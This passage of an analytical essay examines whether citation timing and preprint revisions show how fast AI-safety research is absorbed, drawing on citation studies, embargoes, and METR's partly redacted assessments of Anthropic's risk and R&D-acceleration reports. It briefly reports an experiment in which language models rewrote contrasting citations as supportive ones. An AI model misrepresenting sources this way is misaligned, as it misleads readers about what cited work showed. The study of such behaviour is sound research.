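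About 30% of the laboratories' contributions were highly cited, compared with 16% of everyone else's. But the laboratories' 36.3% share of all contributions is based on a total that includes 112 with no citation count, which could not have qualified as highly cited. If all 112 were blog posts by people outside the laboratories, the laboratories' share of the rest would be about 48%, only four points below their share of highly cited contributions. The true gap is probably between four points and the gap calculated from the 36.3%, since laboratories publish blog posts too.

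Industry's citation lead also appears in AI research more broadly. In their study of AI conference papers, Gnewuch and Ruas found that 12% of industry-funded papers had a high citation impact, compared with 4% of papers with other funding and 2% of those with no funding. This may be because companies have larger audiences, better-known authors or results that more people can use.

Laboratory researchers also get early access to new models. A language model scored how much each of the 521 contributions depended on advanced AI systems. Stronger models had helped produce, or been essential to, 55% of the highly cited papers it scored, compared with 36% of all scored contributions. These scores are rough. When the dataset's author checked ten by hand, five matched and the other five were off by one level on a four-level scale.

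Company authorship could affect first citations in the same way: a safety paper from OpenAI might get its first citation sooner than an equally useful one from a small university. Neither dataset can confirm this, because both record only total citations. If companies write a larger share of safety papers than of capability papers, their advantage could hide slow uptake of everyone else's safety work.

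### A community that may cite itself

Safety papers could also get quick citations from within a close-knit community. Roytburg and Miller's homophily figure of 83.1% is the share of collaborations that stayed within either safety or ethics. Among collaborations that involved a safety researcher, 73.5% were with another safety researcher.

However, Roytburg and Miller compared safety only with ethics. Their network contains no capability research, such as papers on making models faster or more accurate, so it can't show whether the people who build AI systems work with safety researchers or ignore them. It also includes only authors with at least two papers in the sample. Half of those authors matched both safety and ethics keywords, which suggests the divide is less complete than the 83.1% figure implies.

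The separation was also weaker when Roytburg and Miller linked papers that shared an author. Only 46.5% of the links from safety papers led to other safety papers. They attribute this to a small number of authors who publish with both communities.

They emphasize how few people connect the two fields. When they traced the shortest chains of co-authors between safety and ethics researchers, the best-connected 5% of authors accounted for 88.1% of the connections. But the figure was still 86.4% when they shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random, so most of the concentration comes from a few people having many co-authors, as in most research networks. Better evidence of a divide is that only 16.9% of pairs of safety and ethics researchers were within five steps of each other, compared with 21.5% under random labels.

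Roytburg and Miller chose co-authorship over citations because citations are a noisy sign of how readers received a paper. In their preprint, they acknowledge that co-authorship misses influence between people who never work together. For example, engineers on an AI company's product team might read every paper by a safety researcher who has never written one with any of them.

We also can't convert a co-authorship figure into a citation figure. *A small world of citations?* (2011) examined how often authors in many disciplines cite their co-authors and their co-authors' co-authors. The tendency varied widely between fields, even after adjusting for the length of reference lists and the size of each author's network. Authors in two fields with the same collaboration pattern could therefore cite people in their own networks at very different rates.

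Citation links can also be used to define the field. Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) did this in *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety*, using a map that groups publications by their citations to one another. CSET studied how safety research had grown, which countries were active in it and which publications had been influential. The same groups would be a poor basis for measuring insularity, because papers that cite each other are more likely to be placed in the same group.

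A close community can make time to first citation misleading even after the analyst removes self-citations. *Citation Analysis of Computer Systems Papers* gives estimates that self-citations make up 10% to 40% of citations, depending on the field. Removing them still leaves citations from friends, former colleagues and people in the same training program. Suppose these readers first cite a new safety paper two months after it is posted, but nobody who builds AI systems cites it for a year. It would have the same time to first citation as a capability paper that a stranger found, used in a new model and cited after two months.

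The safety community may be becoming more open to outsiders. In the conference tracker, five of the nine safety papers from 2019 had an identifiable link to an established safety organization or funder, compared with 150 of 954 in 2026. Some links are hard to detect, so the true number for 2026 is probably higher, but most of the recent growth seems to come from researchers outside the established groups. Roytburg and Miller's main results combine six years of papers, so they can't show whether the divide has narrowed.

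### Learning from human feedback

The hardest papers to classify are about learning from human feedback. In this method, people compare a language model's answers and choose the ones they prefer. Developers use those choices to train a reward model, then adjust the language model so that its answers score higher. Depending on which answers people prefer, this should make the language model more honest and harmless, or clearer and more useful as a product.

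Delaney and colleagues point out that training with human feedback began as a safety technique and also made chatbots more helpful. AI companies now use it as a standard step in building chatbots. Papers on improving it were the largest group in the study's sample, making up 31 of the 80 safety papers from companies over two and a half years, and excluding them leaves 49. Delaney and colleagues conclude that no clear boundary separates safety research from capability research.

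Other studies also count this work as safety. *AI Safety for Everyone* (Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, 2025) reviewed 383 mostly peer-reviewed papers under a definition so broad that the largest group dealt with noisy data and outliers. It used citation counts to pick influential examples for each type of risk, including the instruction-following paper missing from Strauss and colleagues' data. Silva also counts alignment training as safety, and the 398 papers on it make up 18.2% of the safety total. Strauss and colleagues define alignment to include making systems "functional, helpful, and harmless", which could cover a lot of ordinary product development.

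An invented example shows how much the choice could matter. Suppose 32 of 40 papers on human feedback are cited within six months of being posted, as are 24 of 60 safety papers on other topics and 150 of 300 papers on capabilities.

| Where the human-feedback papers go | Safety papers cited within six months | Capability papers cited within six months | Faster group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | 56 of 100 (56%) | 150 of 300 (50%) | Safety |
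| Capability | 24 of 60 (40%) | 182 of 340 (54%) | Capability |
| Both | 56 of 100 (56%) | 182 of 340 (54%) | Safety, slightly |
| Neither | 24 of 60 (40%) | 150 of 300 (50%) | Capability |

Safety papers come out ahead or behind depending on the label, though the papers and their citation dates are the same in every row.

There is a good case for counting human feedback as safety research. Safety researchers developed the method and companies built it into their main products, which is about as complete as absorption gets. If an analyst instead classified papers by their current use, any safety technique that companies adopted would move to the capability group, and only the techniques they ignored would remain. This would make safety research look slow to spread, because the techniques that had spread would no longer be counted as safety research.

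On the other hand, many people cite the human-feedback papers because the method makes a model more useful. Those citations show that AI developers take up safety work when it also improves a product, but not that they would take up a result that made a product slower or more expensive. Classifying papers by their stated aims also has a weakness, since authors can describe almost any improvement in instruction following as alignment.

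The problem extends beyond human feedback. *Safetywashing* (2024) compared AI models' scores on safety benchmarks (standard tests) with their general capabilities. About half of the benchmarks were closely related to capability. Scores on alignment and truthfulness tests mostly rose as models became more capable, while bias tests had a weaker relationship with capability. Measures of sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users or agree with them, moved in the opposite direction from capability.

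Researchers who use these benchmarks can report progress on safety when their model has only become more capable. For example, a more capable model may give more truthful answers even if nobody has worked on truthfulness. A classifier that reads only titles and abstracts would probably count a paper reporting such progress as safety research. It doesn't follow that half of safety research is really capability research, since a method that improves truthfulness may add nothing to a model's other abilities.

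### The closest evidence on testing and revision

An error in Delaney and colleagues' code had excluded some relevant papers from their study of safety research. They finished a corrected version in September 2024, explained the error in a note on the first page and left the original on arXiv. Strauss and colleagues later used the study to build part of their own dataset. Nobody has counted how often papers on safety methods are both corrected and reused by other groups.

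*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) is closer to a systematic check. It describes a preregistered study of alignment papers, meaning the researchers publicly recorded their plan in advance. In a pilot, they found no independent verification in any of the papers they examined. This is a worrying sign about testing, but the pilot didn't measure how quickly other researchers cited the papers or how often authors revised them. It also lacked a matching sample of capability papers, so it can't show whether safety research does worse than the rest of the field.

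The conference tracker could be a starting point for the missing study. Its creators have published their labels, which cover both safety and general capability papers, and they suggest studying citation networks in future work. They link each safety paper to its OpenReview page, which may show when new versions were uploaded. The study would still need the date each paper first appeared and the date of its first citation. Its results would cover only papers accepted at three conferences, so they would leave out most research on control and model organisms.

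## Whether citations and revisions show that a result was used

If a study found that safety papers receive their first citations as quickly as capability papers, it would show that researchers notice safety results promptly. It would show that the field absorbs those results only if the papers cited early are also the ones people go on to use, test or correct.

### What an early first citation predicts

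There is evidence that AI papers cited sooner also tend to receive more citations later. *Analyzing the Factors Influencing the Waiting Time to First Citation* (Kumari, Uddin and colleagues, 2020) covers Web of Science papers on robotics and AI from 2008 to 2017, including 22,383 on AI. Of the 16,414 AI papers with any citations, 34% were first cited in the calendar year they appeared and 43% in the next.

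Among papers with at least one citation, the correlation between time to first citation and average citations per year was −0.27. Papers that waited longer had a weak tendency to collect fewer citations per year. The wait accounts for about 7% of the variation in yearly citations (the square of the correlation).

Some of this 7% may come from how the yearly average is calculated, since it seems to include the years before the first citation. Suppose two papers each receive four citations a year once people start citing them, and we observe both for six years. If people cite one from the start and the other only after three years, their averages are four and two, even though readers ended up equally interested in both.

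Kumari and colleagues also didn't adjust for authors' fame or for a paper's topic within its field. Either could produce the correlation by itself. In the invented example below, famous authors' papers get 40 citations and unknown authors' papers get 10, regardless of when the first citation arrives.

| Papers | Early first citation | Late first citation |
|---|---|---|
| 100 by famous authors | 80 papers with 40 citations each | 20 papers with 40 citations each |
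| 100 by unknown authors | 20 papers with 10 citations each | 80 papers with 10 citations each |
| Average for all 200 | 34 citations | 16 citations |

Papers first cited early average more than twice as many citations as those first cited late. But once we know who wrote a paper, the timing of its first citation doesn't help predict its eventual total.

A popular topic could also bring a paper both an early first citation and a large total. *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (2024) found that AI-related papers received more citations per year than other papers throughout their lives, and that their yearly citations rose faster at the start.

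Kumari and colleagues checked whether the number of authors could explain the correlation. Among 3,497 AI papers with only one or two authors, it was still −0.22, so team size doesn't explain most of it. This check doesn't rule out a researcher's fame or a topic's popularity, since either can affect papers by small teams too.

If the funder only wants to forecast citation totals, she may not care what causes the correlation. The cause matters if she wants to learn about the results themselves. When the authors' fame drives both the early citation and the total, the early citation is mostly evidence that they are well known, which she could have learned from the first page of the paper.

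She also shouldn't give up on papers that start slowly. In Kumari and colleagues' data, 9,683 AI papers had no citation by the end of the year after publication, and 3,714 of them (38%) received one later. The true share is probably higher, because the 9,683 include papers from 2016 and 2017 that had little or no time left to be cited. These counts seem to contradict Kumari and colleagues' conclusion that such papers are very unlikely to be cited later.

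Her forecast would be much better if she waited somewhat longer. *Assessing the varying level of impact measurement accuracy* ranked Italian publications from 2001 by their citations at the end of each year, then compared each ranking with the one at the end of 2008. The study printed correlations for eight fields, and the table shows four of them.

| Field | End of 2001 | End of 2002 | End of 2003 |
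|---|---|---|---|
| Astronomy and astrophysics | 0.60 | 0.91 | 0.97 |
| Biochemistry and molecular biology | 0.42 | 0.82 | 0.93 |
| Electrical and electronic engineering | 0.24 | 0.67 | 0.85 |
| Applied mathematics | 0.26 | 0.59 | 0.79 |

At the end of 2001, most of these publications had no citations, so the ranking mostly separated papers with an early first citation from the rest. It predicted the 2008 ranking poorly. Adding one more year of citations greatly improved the prediction in every field. These results slightly overstate how well the early rankings predict later citations, because the 2008 totals include the early ones. AI papers accumulate citations faster, so the improvement might come within months, but the funder would still do better to count citations for a while than to stop at the first.

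### Papers that the field notices late

Some important papers go almost unnoticed for years before researchers start citing them heavily. Informetricians call this delayed recognition and the papers sleeping beauties. The more often this happens, the more the funder risks by dropping a line of work that nobody has cited yet.

Glänzel and Garfield (2004), in *The Myth of Delayed Recognition*, argue that papers with few citations at first are almost never heavily cited later. They searched about 450,000 papers from 1980 for those with few citations in the first five years and many in the next fifteen. "Many" meant at least 50 citations, or ten times the average for the journal. Only 60 papers qualified, or 1.3 in every 10,000.

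In *Defining and Identifying Sleeping Beauties in Science*, Ke, Ferrara and colleagues (2015) object that such counts depend on arbitrary thresholds, and propose a measure without any, the beauty coefficient. To calculate it, we plot a paper's citations per year and draw a straight line from its first year to its peak year. For each year up to the peak, we subtract the actual citations from the height of the line and divide by the actual citations, or by 1 if there were none. The coefficient is the sum of these yearly values.

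For example, suppose a paper receives no citations in its first four years and eight in its fifth. The line rises through 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8, so the coefficient is 0 + 2 + 4 + 6 + 0 = 12. A paper whose citations followed that line would score 0.

Ke and colleagues calculated the coefficient for 22 million papers and found no gap between ordinary papers and sleeping beauties. Most papers had low coefficients, and higher ones were steadily rarer. A 1935 paper on quantum mechanics by Einstein, Podolsky and Rosen had one of the highest, and its citations began rising sharply in 1994. A search that stops after 20 years, as Glänzel and Garfield's did, would miss a paper like this.

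Both studies found that extreme cases are a tiny share of all papers, so they disagree less than their titles suggest. Ke and colleagues also found that milder delays are common and that some last more than half a century.

Papers that are first cited late usually receive few citations. Lachance and Larivière, in *On the Citation Lifecycle of Papers with Delayed Recognition*, followed 127,284 papers from 1963 to 1975 that went uncited for at least ten years and were cited afterward. Of these, 92.6% received one to five citations. Only 82 papers, or 0.06%, received more than 50, compared with 11.3% of papers that were first cited sooner.

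But a sleeping beauty doesn't necessarily have a late first citation. If the paper in the example above had received one citation in its second year, its beauty coefficient would have dropped only from 12 to 11, while its time to first citation would have fallen by three years. Glänzel and Garfield give a real example, a 1980 paper on why the semiconductor gallium nitride glows yellow. It had only two citations by 1992, then received 20 to 30 a year from 1996 onward. Judged by time to first citation, this paper could have been classed as a quick success or a failure, depending on when the first of those two citations came, and neither label would have described it well.

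Late recognition often comes from outside a paper's own field. For about 80% of the 1,000 papers with the highest beauty coefficients, at least three quarters of the citations came from other disciplines. For example, Wayne Zachary's 1977 social science study of how a small group split apart received few citations for decades. Then Michelle Girvan and Mark Newman used its data to test a method for finding communities in networks, and the data became a standard test case in network science.

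Safety research may be especially prone to such delays. A method for overseeing systems that outperform their human supervisors has few users until those systems exist. The people who eventually need it may be engineers who have never read a safety paper. Ke and colleagues suggest that work on a topic can come too early to attract attention, even when its authors are already famous.

A late surge in citations may not reveal neglected merit. *A mathematical theory of citing* describes a simulation in which scientists pick their references at random. It produced ordinary papers that faded after ten years, but also "sleeping beauties", papers that are little cited for years and then surge.

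The funder can get an earlier warning by asking someone who knows the subject. *Delayed recognition* (Rousseau, 2018) reports a case in which an expert identified a neglected paper several years before citation analysis could have. The funder would probably learn more about her nine still-uncited papers from a few hours of an expert's reading than from another year of citation data.

### What a citation does in a text

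Later citations could still be poor evidence of use, because authors cite papers for many reasons. Some citations only give background. In others, the author runs the cited method, builds on it, compares it with something else or disputes it. Several studies have sorted citations in computing papers by purpose.

In *Citation Classification for Behavioral Analysis of a Scientific Field* (Jurgens, Kumar and colleagues, 2016), two trained annotators labeled the purpose of each of 1,969 citations in language-processing papers and marked whether it was essential for understanding the citing paper's contribution. More than half of the citations gave background, and none of those were marked essential. Almost all citations for a method or data that the citing paper used were marked essential, compared with 23% of citations that made comparisons.

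Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Citing Less Critically*, used a language model to label each citation in 1,746 language-processing papers from 2025 conferences as supporting the cited work, contrasting with it or only mentioning it. The model's labels matched those of human annotators fairly well.

Two other studies looked for use of the cited work. *An Analysis of the Impact of Gold Open Access Publications* (2024) counted the citations that Semantic Scholar, a free academic search engine, marks as influential because they use or extend the cited work. Trišović, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *Science Is Falling Behind the Frontier*, examined about half a million papers that cite foundation models, which are large AI models that people can adapt to many tasks. They found that over five years, for every 100 papers that ran or customized a model, another 160 only discussed one, so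 counting citations overstated real adoption by 160%.

| Study | What it classified | Background or mention | Use or extension | Comparison or contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jurgens and colleagues | 1,969 language-processing citations | 52% | 20% | 17% |
| Liu and colleagues | Citations in 1,746 language-processing papers | 60% | 21%, including simple agreement | 19% |
| *An Analysis of the Impact of Gold Open Access Publications* | 17.1 million computer science citations | Not separated | 4.8% | Not separated |
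| Trišović and colleagues | Papers citing foundation models | 62% | 38% | Included in background |

Foundation models are an unusually favorable case because their developers build them for other people to use, whereas an ordinary research paper may offer nothing to download. The 4.8%, by contrast, is probably too low, since software assigned the labels and may miss uses that the text doesn't make obvious. Jurgens and colleagues describe a passage that introduces a new dataset in one sentence and cites ImageNet, a large image collection, in the next. The second sentence looks like background when read alone, but the new dataset is built on ImageNet.

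Citations that compare or contrast are also hard to interpret. Liu and colleagues' contrasting group includes papers that dispute a finding and papers that use an older method as a baseline that a new method should beat. Researchers who cite a baseline have used the method, and to some extent tested it, only if they ran it themselves instead of copying its score from the original paper.

We can use these shares to estimate roughly how many citing papers someone would have to read to find a use, assuming that each citation has the same chance of being a use, independently of the others.

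| Chance that a citation is a use | At least one use in the first citation | In the first five | In the first ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.8% | 5% | 22% | 39% |
| 20% | 20% | 67% | 89% |

Even at the higher rate, four out of five first citations would come from papers that don't use the result. Reading the first ten papers to cite each result would be much more informative than recording the date of the first citation, and for thirty results it would mean reading at most 300 papers.

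Early citations may be better evidence of use than average ones. *In-depth Research Impact Summarization through Fine-Grained Temporal Citation Analysis* (2025) classified 70,000 citations in psychology, medicine and computer science by whether they revealed any real impact. Those in computer science tended not to, except when the cited papers were recent. This suggests that AI researchers use new work at first and later cite it as background. Liu and colleagues likewise found that papers cited for contrast were 2.25 years old on average, compared with 3.07 years for papers that were only mentioned. Neither study isolated first citations, which may include more self-citations and hasty additions to a list of related work.

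AI writing tools could make citations less informative about whether a result was tested. Liu and colleagues removed citation sentences from the 2025 papers, gave the surrounding text to six language models, and asked each to write a replacement with real references. Contrasting citations made up 19% of those written by people and 11% to 17% of those written by the models. The models replaced 12.5% to 31% of the contrasting sentences with supporting ones, but rarely did the reverse.

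The experiment shows what models write when nobody corrects them. Authors who use these models may check the text, and newer models may behave differently. But if authors accept the generated sentences, a paper that failed to reproduce a safety method could cite it approvingly, and a classifier would count the citation as support.

### Slower clocks in patents and medicine

Researchers can cite a result long before anyone uses it outside research. Biomedicine has the best records of this delay, because patents, clinical trials and treatment guidelines all cite papers.

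In *Comparing scientific and technological impact of biomedical research*, Ke (2018) followed papers cited by both US patents and other papers. Within five years of publication, nearly all had been cited by another paper, but only 30% had been cited by a patent. The median gap between the first paper citation and the first patent citation was seven years.

The difference is much larger for biomedical papers in general. Patents had cited only 4% of the 23 million papers in the database Ke used, and the comparison excluded the rest. Thirty percent of 4% is 1.2%, so only about one biomedical paper in 80 gets a patent citation within five years.

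The delay in use is shorter than the seven years, because Ke dated each citation to when the patent was granted, and inventors apply well before then. A patent citation also doesn't prove use, because US applicants must disclose relevant earlier work they know about, and examiners can add references the inventors never read.

Patents and papers also tend to cite different research. Of the 1% of papers with the most patent citations, only 18% were in the top 1% by citations from other papers. For example, a 1990 paper on which changes a protein can tolerate received 385 citations from papers and 2,748 from patents. Its first citation from a paper came in the year it appeared and its first from a patent came the year after, so the time to first citation was short for both. But yearly citations from papers peaked after one year, while those from patents kept rising for 20 years.

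Clinical use is similarly selective. *How biomedical papers accumulated their clinical citations* (Li, Tang and Lu, 2024) found that clinical trials or guidelines had cited only 20.55% of 23 million biomedical papers from 1940 to 2013. The cited papers on animals or cells had received an average of about 25 ordinary citations before their first clinical one, so their first citation typically came long before any sign of clinical use.

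These delays probably don't carry over to AI, because a new drug has to pass years of trials, while an engineer at an AI company can try a new safety method the day it appears. The more useful lesson from biomedicine is that citation by researchers and use in practice are separate events that happen at different times, and that many papers are cited but never used.

A result can be used even if no researcher cites it. Ke found 6,166 papers that patents had cited but no other paper had. In AI, a company might build a detector from a safety paper into its monitoring system within a month and never write a paper about it. Judged by citations, the detector would look unabsorbed until another researcher cited it.

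Researchers tend to use models that are several years old. Trišović and colleagues found that the foundation models researchers adopted were 3.3 years old on average in linguistics and 6.0 years old in physics. Much of a method's use can therefore come after a funder's yearly review. These averages don't measure how long a new model takes to get its first user, because people keep using established models for years.

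### Ten alignment papers without independent verification

The pilot study mentioned earlier, from *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, found no independent verification in any of its ten alignment papers. Four were on learning from human feedback, three on red-teaming and safety evaluation, two on interpretability and one on robustness. The study's author, Keivan Navaie, recorded whether each paper cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external red-teaming study of its own central claim.

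None of the ten papers in the pilot cited independent verification, but with so small a sample, true rates from 0 to 27.8% are reasonably compatible with that result (95% confidence interval). When the count is zero, the upper limit is 3.8415 / (*n* + 3.8415), where *n* is the number of papers. If 10% of all alignment papers cited independent verification, a random sample of ten would contain none about 35% of the time.

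(The formula comes from a paper that Edwin Wilson published in 1927. It is among the 15 most extreme sleeping beauties that Ke and colleagues found, with citations that took off in 1999.)

The interval covers only sampling error. Navaie labeled all the papers himself, so nobody knows how often a second reader would have disagreed. The planned full study will have at least 30 papers and two coders. If it also finds no independent verification, the upper limit will fall to about 11%.

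The pilot's choice of measure is a bigger problem for anyone interested in absorption. Other groups usually replicate a result after publication, so the original paper can cite the replication only if its authors revise it. A zero therefore shows that authors rarely arrange an outside check before publication, but other groups may still have tested the results later.

In the same pilot, four of the ten papers reported worst-case or adversarial tests: all three on red-teaming and safety evaluation, and the one on robustness, where such tests are the subject of the research. Nine of the ten discussed their limitations, but an outside group would still have to check the results.

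Preprint versions could supply some of the missing evidence. Version 3 of the invented detector paper, which reports a lower figure, could cite the group whose replication failed. An analyst who compared the reference lists of v1 and v3 would find the new reference and, after reading it, have dated evidence that the result was tested and corrected.

Authors have little reason to post a new version just to cite a replication, especially an unfavorable one. A more reliable method is to search the papers that cite the original for any that reran its experiments. Doing this for the pilot's ten papers would have given much better evidence of whether the field tests alignment research.

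### Replications, code, system cards and policy documents

Several other public records can show use or testing that citation dates and version counts miss. The table shows how they apply to the invented detector paper.

| Record | What it could show | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| A replication | Another group ran the detector and compared its results with the original | Failed or unsurprising replications may never appear in public |
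| Reused code | Other projects contain the detector's code or depend on it | Copies and automated downloads may involve no real use |
| A developer's system card | A company ran the detector on a new model | The company may have ignored the result |
| A policy document | Officials or their advisers knew of the finding | The citation may only provide background |

A replication is the best evidence that a result was tested, and it's useful whether it succeeds or fails. But it's hard to decide what counts as a replication. A group that runs the original code on the original model and gets the same number has shown that the code works. Writing new code and trying a newer model tests whether the finding holds more widely. If that test fails, the original result may have been wrong, or it may have been right only for older models.

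Reused code is better evidence of use than a citation, because a program that depends on the detector's code usually can't run without it. Code also reveals uses that citations leave out. Trišović and colleagues warn that their study misses models that researchers used without citing them, a problem that earlier work found with research software. Download counts are much weaker evidence. Many programmers run automatic tests that download the same package every time they change their own code, so one project can account for thousands of downloads.

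AI companies publish system cards with new models to describe the models' abilities, risks and safety tests. A safety method can work only if the people building AI systems apply it, and system cards can provide evidence that they have. If a card reports the detector's results on a new model, the company has used the detector at least once. To show that the results affected anything, the card would also have to report a consequence, such as more training or a delayed release.

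A company can also adopt its own researchers' work more easily than anyone else's. If a company's own researchers developed the detector, mentioning it in the company's system card is like a self-citation. Adoption by a rival company would be stronger evidence that the method is useful.

Policy documents are the closest match to clinical guidelines, but they're less direct evidence of use. A clinical guideline recommends what doctors should do and cites the studies behind each recommendation. A government report on AI may cite the detector paper only to show that dishonest answers are a concern. If a regulator required companies to run the detector, or an official testing body included it in its own evaluations, that would be better evidence.

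All four kinds of record show the use of some safety research better than others. A proof that no detector can catch every false answer, unlike a detector, comes with no code for others to run. The proof might still change what researchers attempt, but the only public trace could be a sentence in a later paper explaining why it took a different approach. For theoretical work like this, the best available evidence of use may be a citation that someone has read in context.

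## Safety work that is unindexed or deliberately unpublished

The invented detector paper is easy to track because it is on arXiv. Other safety results appear only on a forum or company website, come out months late, have important evidence removed before release, or never come out. Each of these cases distorts time to first citation and preprint revision differently.

| What happens to the result | Time to first citation | Version history |
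|---|---|---|
| It is public, but the citation database has no record of it | The database may miss the result, its citations or both | New text may replace the old without a trace |
| Its holders publish it late | The measured wait leaves out the private months | Corrections from before the release don't appear |
| They publish it with passages removed | Readers can cite the conclusion at once but can't test it | Changes to the missing passages stay hidden |
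| They never publish it | The clock never starts | There are no public versions |

### Forum posts and company blogs

Safety researchers publish a lot of work on company blogs and on discussion sites such as the Alignment Forum. This may be especially true of topics that rarely appear at conferences, such as AI control.

Citation databases cover little informal safety writing, such as forum posts, which causes errors even for the papers they do cover. Suppose a paper introduces a detector, and 30 days later an outside researcher writes a forum post about trying it on a new model. The database doesn't include the forum, so the first outside citation it lists is a background mention on day 118. The measured time to first citation is therefore 88 days too long, and that citation shows only that someone noticed the paper, even though someone had already tested its method.

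This error makes safety papers look slow to be cited if their readers write on forums more than readers of capability papers do. Forum posts can also make the wait for a first citation look too short. Suppose researchers describe a result in a post in January, turn it into a preprint in May and get their first citation in June. Counting from the preprint gives a wait of one month, but the result had been public since January, so the true wait is five months.

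Strauss and colleagues found no papers from Anthropic in OpenAlex, although the database includes most arXiv papers. They collected research from Anthropic's and OpenAI's websites instead, and looked elsewhere for missing citation counts. When they tested which papers were among the most-cited 1%, they replaced missing counts with zeros, which would have treated OpenAI's paper on following instructions as uncited. In a study of first citations, the same method would record every paper with an unknown count as not yet cited, including 112 of the 521 safety contributions in the dataset described earlier.

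Company websites are incomplete too. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026) counted 59 posts on OpenAI's blog, 86 on Anthropic's and 233 papers in Google DeepMind's publication index. A language model classified each item from its title. The share of Anthropic's posts about safety had fallen over time, which the author called the biggest surprise in the data.

A reader then pointed out that Anthropic has a second website for alignment research, which the count seemed to have left out. The reader shared an AI-compiled list of 15 items that appeared only there. One was a set of fellowship announcements, and the other 14 included research on detecting lies and the findings of a joint evaluation with OpenAI. The author agreed that the count needed a new version.

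Fourteen posts could noticeably change the result. If 43 of the 86 posts in the count (50%) were about safety, adding the 14 would make it 57 of 100 (57%). If Anthropic was moving its safety posts to the second site, safety's share of posts on the first would fall even if the company did as much safety research as before. The people working on capabilities may also have begun to write more, as the author suggested.

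Delaney and colleagues found the company papers for their study by searching arXiv titles for keywords and following links from company websites. A reader who knew Google DeepMind's interpretability research reported that the search had missed about half of it. The researchers acknowledged the limitation but didn't add the papers the reader had found, because they hadn't searched the other companies' work in the same way.

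### Web pages without a version history

arXiv keeps every version of a preprint, but the owner of an ordinary web page can replace its text and leave no public copy of the original. The code behind Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), for example, includes the time of publication and the time of the latest modification. The two are the same. If Anthropic edited the page, the second time would normally change, but a reader still couldn't tell what the edit was or how many others had come before it. Web archives save copies of some pages, but they can miss an edit that happens between two saves.

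The count of company posts, for example, has one copy on the author's website and another on a forum. Only the forum copy includes a warning that the margins of error for the three companies overlap or nearly overlap, so the data can't support a firm ranking. Neither copy is a numbered version of the other, and someone who reads only the website copy has no reason to look for a second one.

The exchange about Anthropic's second website took place in the forum's comments. It was a quick and useful response to a mistake, but it produced no citation or new version in any database. Counting such posts as unrevised would make safety researchers look slower to correct their work than they are.

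Outside reviewers sometimes keep a better record of a report's revisions. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, reviewed the 11 February and 3 March versions of an Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by one of Anthropic's models (METR, 2026). It published both reviews with an appendix on how they differed, so readers can see how METR's assessment changed even if only one version of Anthropic's report stays online.

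### Results released late

In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that Google DeepMind had made it harder for its researchers to publish. The report drew on seven current and former DeepMind scientists, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind's new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). An excerpt in Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025) describes a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI. Researchers also often had to persuade several staff members that a paper was worth publishing. The embargo could presumably apply to safety papers on generative AI, though it wasn't specifically about safety research.

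An embargo makes the field's response look faster than it was, because time to first citation is counted from posting. Suppose a company's researchers finish a safety result in January, the company holds it for six months, and another group cites it two months after it is posted. The recorded time is two months, although the first citation came eight months after the result was finished. For a university group that also finishes a result in January but posts it immediately, the two times are the same.

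| Result | Finished | Posted | First cited | Time to first citation | Time since the result existed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company, six-month embargo | January | July | September | 2 months | 8 months |
| University, no embargo | January | January | May | 4 months | 4 months |

Both times to first citation are correct, and they measure how quickly other researchers responded once they could read each paper. But the university's result reached the literature in half the time, and anyone who compared only the times to first citation would think it was slower.

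The embargo also gives the company's researchers six months to find mistakes before anyone outside can see them, so their v1 may need fewer corrections than the university's. If the funder reviews her results in spring, the embargoed paper won't be in her data.

An embargo shouldn't reduce the number of papers for long. If a company finishes ten papers a month and in January starts holding each one for six months, it will publish 60 that year and 120 in every later year. Strauss and colleagues found some evidence that public AI research declined between 2023 and 2024, most steeply at Google DeepMind. They suggest that DeepMind may have been publishing less for competitive reasons, and that its shift from pure research to Google's Gemini products probably contributed. A delay alone couldn't explain a decline that lasted several years.

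*Publication Policies and Model-Sharing Decisions* (Wasil, Siegmann and colleagues) recommends that AI companies store sensitive findings in private, time-stamped repositories. If a company later released the time stamp along with the paper, an analyst could calculate how long publication was delayed, whether by two months or eight.

### Reports with missing passages

Redaction lets people cite a conclusion without seeing the evidence for it. The most prominent recent case is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR used internal data and staff interviews to estimate how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, and concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

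Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had done so. METR could share its main conclusions, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying this would protect confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, though it found some of the redactions hard to describe without revealing what they hid.

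METR published the assessment on 5 November. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) discussed it at length four days later, and *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) did so the day after. A citation database would probably include neither article, but if it included them, the time to first citation would be four days.

Testing the assessment is much harder. Readers can check the estimate based on published benchmark scores, which Brinsa says ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on METR's assumptions. They can't check the analysis of what might stop research from accelerating further, which Mowshowitz lists among the redactions. Brinsa quotes METR's view that readers have to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal". Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, also acknowledged that the redactions made the work harder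 to check.

A public report can also leave out uncertainty that the private version includes. In August, Anthropic's public risk report put the speedup from AI at less than a factor of two. According to Brinsa, the private version gave a central estimate just below two and called a figure above two plausible, though Anthropic thought the estimate was more likely too high than too low. METR read the private version for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the July models were low, but thought Anthropic might already have crossed its own early warning threshold. METR published this partial disagreement, but nobody without its access could have tested the claim in the same way.

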